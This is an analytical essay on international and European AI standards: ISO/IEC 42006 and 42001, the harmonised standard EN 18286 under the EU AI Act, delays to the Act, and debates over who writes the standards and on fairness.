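ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate means little if the auditor doesn't understand AI. In Kyoto, Rhode expected it in the spring or summer of 2024, and Jones and Tan's slides gave a date of 8 July 2024. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, about a year later than either forecast.

Certifiers already had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the new standard adds criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff, because the market is new. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can also use it to assess certifiers.

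When the standard came out, BSI said it would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. By then certifiers had been able to work without it for a year and a half, and BSI had done so for customers including KPMG Australia. The early certificates aren't necessarily bad, but a buyer should ask which rules the auditor followed and who had accredited it. BMTA did not report the first UKAS accreditation for this work, which went to BSI, until 2026.

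There is little public evidence on the uptake of ISO/IEC 42001, and even less on its effects. BSI's research, summarised in its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), found that 65% of business leaders saw tangible benefits from AI but only 24% had an AI governance programme. These figures suggest a large potential market for the standard, but they do not measure how many companies use it or whether certified companies have fewer failures.

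### The European editions

Rhode expected ISO/IEC 42006 to be "very interesting for compliance with the EU AI Act", but it has mattered less so far. Leon Smith reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI.

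Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 as an ordinary voluntary standard. EVS (2026) lists the Estonian edition as valid from 1 April, with no EU directive or regulation attached to it. BSI now sells the British version as *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). It withdrew its 2023 edition that March, almost certainly because the European edition replaced it. The underlying international text is still the 2023 version.

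The European standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the EU's Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). BSI says its experts helped lead the work. EN 18286 is stricter about the choices that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. In EN 18286, "quality" means meeting the provider's obligations under the EU AI Act, and Leon Smith explains that a provider may not simply select from a list of controls, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft included an annex mapping it to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system need not start again.

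## The 2024 essay on voluntary standards in AI regulation

An EU law gives EN 18286 its legal weight in Europe. Rhode wrote about this use of standards in February 2024, in a short essay for the Foundation for Science and Technology, a British organisation that hosts debates on science policy. The Foundation was about to hold an event on whether and how AI can be regulated.

*The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* (Rhode, 2024) begins with how varied AI is. Self-driving cars use it, and so does the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. The term covers several techniques, and people sometimes use it for a larger system in which AI is only one component. Legislators can't write technical rules for every case, so several governments have set out principles and looked to standards for the detail. A law might require a hiring tool to be accurate, while a standard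 sets out how to measure accuracy and what records to keep.

This arrangement depends on the experts being able to supply the detail. In the essay, Rhode lists robustness among the subjects AI standards cover, but she does not repeat the 2023 guide's warning that researchers had not agreed how to measure it.

### A query that crosses three countries

Rhode also argues that a standard can be worth following even if no law cites it, because a law applies within one jurisdiction, while AI companies use suppliers and serve customers in many. In Rhode's example, someone in Mexico uses a free language model. Within seconds, the query may go to a data centre in Arizona for processing and then, if the user's agreement allows it, to research teams in France. Mexico, the United States and France have different laws, but organisations in all three could follow the same international standard.

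With the standard, the Mexican company could ask the data centre and the researchers for the same kind of certificate, and all of them could use the same definitions of risk. Whether the user's query may go to France would still depend on privacy law and the user's agreement.

The example also omits why the companies would make the effort. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies readily adopt some standards because their products won't work together otherwise. Trains, for example, cannot run from one track to another if the gauges differ. AI systems from different companies have much less need to work together, and most AI standards aim to prevent harm or to help companies deal with different countries' rules. Preventing harm costs a company money, while much of the benefit goes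 to others, so companies usually need some pressure from regulators, customers or the press.

In some industries a dominant customer can provide this pressure by insisting that its suppliers be certified. Developers of general-purpose AI sell to so many kinds of business that few customers have that much leverage. Interviewees also worried that a certificate for a particular language model could lose its value soon after being issued, because developers keep changing the models. Some thought certifying the organisation might be better. Interviewees said companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, which works this way, but that few were adopting other international AI standards.

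A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but it makes a broad exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a country's aims. Roberts and Ziosi note that countries' standards still diverge in practice.

### Britain and Brazil

Rhode's British example was then only a few weeks old. In February 2024 the UK government reaffirmed five principles for regulators to apply to AI. Systems should work safely and reliably and withstand attack. People should be able to find out, as far as the situation calls for it, how a system works and why it reached a decision. Systems should also treat people fairly, someone should be answerable for them, and anyone harmed by a decision should have a way to challenge it.

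The government's guidance to regulators pointed to 17 international standards, as well as government guidelines, that could help them put these principles into practice.

BSI's *Generative AI and Standards* (2023) explains that the UK relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. The government suggests a standard to a regulator, which may recommend it to companies, which may then follow it. The five principles are not law, and following one of the 17 standards does not create a legal presumption that a company has met them. This influence is fairly weak, though a company may well prefer to follow a standard that its regulator has mentioned.

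The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. DSIT's standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, which includes a promise to help more people take part, suggests that voluntary standards will remain important in Britain whether or not such a law is passed.

The Brazilian example was already going out of date when Rhode used it. Rhode cites Bill 21 of 2020 for its use of international standards to turn principles into technical measures. The Chamber of Deputies passed that bill in 2021, but the Senate then worked on a replacement, Bill 2338 of 2023, which it passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber. The new bill sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones, much as the EU does. Bill 21 shows that some Brazilian legislators wanted to use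 standards to put principles into practice, but it never gave any standard legal force.

### Europe's late standards

The EU goes much further. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

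If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The company may use another method, but must show that its method is good enough. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, calls the harmonised standard the easiest and safest route in practice. Following the standard is still voluntary, though many companies will have good reason to treat it as mandatory.

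When Rhode wrote the essay, no standard had gained this status under the Act. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. EN 18286, cited in October 2026, was the first standard to gain the status. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists the rest as still in development.

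EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Suppose a company sells a hiring tool, which the Act treats as high-risk. If the company follows EN 18286, its quality management system is presumed to comply. The presumption doesn't cover the tool's accuracy, its training data or the human oversight of its decisions, because those requirements are in other articles and the standards for them are still to come.

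ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited it. There is also no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one and was pointing developers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but does not give the same presumption.

The missing standards helped to delay the Act. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble lists the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks, as causes of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

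Rhode presented standards as a way for governments to handle a complicated technology, but did not discuss what happens if the standards are late. In Europe, a committee of volunteers fell behind, and people the law might have protected have to wait. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as largely cosmetic and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. The extra time could still be very useful to a company that accepts the demands but doesn't know how to meet them, provided that JTC 21 finishes well before the new deadlines.

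### Who should decide what is fair

Relying on standards also gives committees some influence over public policy. Rhode acknowledges that AI regulation must take account of wider public concerns and says some standards bodies already do this. Rhode's example is BSI's Consumer and Public Interest Network, which has representatives on committees. Rhode adds that broader participation is "a continuing goal".

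Consumer representatives who gain a place may still be outmatched. One of the Oxford interviewees said big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Others said multinational companies can put staff on several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote.

Even a well-balanced technical committee may not be the right body to make some of these decisions. Goodman discusses the draft AI Act's requirement for data to be sufficiently representative. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained tools to detect the disease in adults using data from children who did not have it, and the tools learned to recognise children. Better standards for documenting data might have exposed that mistake. But it's much harder to set a standard for how representative data must be, or how much private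 information a company may collect to achieve that. Goodman calls these "hard normative questions" and thinks European standards bodies are unlikely to answer them. The article proposes working out the answers in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

Roberts and Ziosi used fairness in large language models to examine the same difficulty. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own institutions producing more of them. The questions covered existing AI standards, how well these apply to advanced AI, and which organisations should fill the gaps.

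The researchers chose interviewees for the variety of their views, so the study is good evidence of the problems insiders see but not of how common each opinion is. Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to deal with fairness, partly because countries disagree about it.

Under a US rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If half of the men who apply get interviews, the rate for women should be at least 40%. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. An international committee can avoid such conflicts by being less specific. One ISO and IEC report treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and does not deal with fairness directly.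 This weakens Rhode's argument about borders, because the committee may reach agreement by leaving out the points on which national laws differ.

### Too slow for the frontier

Interviewees also thought the process was too slow for new AI problems. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Many techniques for reducing bias are for systems that sort people or things into categories, such as applicants to interview or reject. Experts agree much less on how to reduce bias in language models, which write text for many purposes, so there is less to base a standard on.

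Rhode's goal of bringing in more of the public may slow down committees that are already late. Some interviewees said that when people could not attend regularly, newcomers replaced them and reopened questions the group had nearly settled. The travel money and fellowships that the AI Standards Hub's partners suggested could also help by letting the same people keep coming.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is fairly well established, and write standards for processes and management. They think faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should do the "leading-edge" technical work. A standard could require a company to test its model before release and act on the results, while an institute publishes the tests and replaces them as models improve. The consortium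 MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, has a formal link to SC 42, but the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

Roberts and Ziosi have a good reply to critics who would go further and replace the formal bodies altogether, as largely happened with internet standards. Companies needed common internet standards to connect their networks, so they had a reason to cooperate. They have less reason to agree on demanding safety standards without outside pressure, which the formal bodies' ties to governments and certifiers can help provide. A consortium that works closely with AI developers may be quicker, but it would not obviously represent the public better.

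Defenders can also point out that in Europe the committee does not have the final say. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated work on the AI Act's standards and that the public could not see which organisations the experts worked for. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21 and that it had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, and member states or the European Parliament can object after it cites one. But the Commission said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard met the legal conditions.

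The European Ombudsman accepted much of this defence in its decision of 25 November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). It found no maladministration, described the Commission's review as meaningful, and encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency. In April the Ombudsman had raised the public's lack of access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership, in a letter published with *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Commission's review can identify a standard that falls short of the law, but a consumer group can't learn from it which company argued for a particular clause or what the committee rejected.

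Rhode's case is therefore much stronger for standards about procedure than for standards that must specify how much unfairness or error is acceptable. A committee can require a company to record and justify its choices without making all of those choices itself. This may help explain why Europe's first harmonised AI standard deals with quality management, but that is only one example, and the standards on data and accuracy may be late for other reasons.

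### What Rhode asked for

Rhode ends the essay by discussing needs other than standards. People need skills and education to understand AI and its risks. Developers need safety tools that are as easy to deploy as AI itself, and relief from market pressure to release products as soon as they work. Rhode also hopes for continued investment in safety as well as innovation.

A standard can set out what a competent auditor or developer should know, but someone still has to teach them. The EU's 2026 amendments replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures to support that understanding, partly because lawmakers thought the original was too much for smaller firms. Similarly, a standard can specify what a safety tool should do, which might make the tool easier to use with different products, but engineers still have to build it.

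A voluntary standard cannot remove the pressure to release early. If one company spends three extra months on testing, it may lose customers to a competitor that skips the tests. The pressure eases only when the law or enough large customers require the competitor to run them too. The EU's high-risk rules might have this effect from December 2027, but only for the systems they cover.

A standard also cannot fund safety research. It can give companies a reason to spend money on safety if customers or regulators demand evidence of compliance, but governments and companies would still need to fund much of the research that Rhode's guide called immature.
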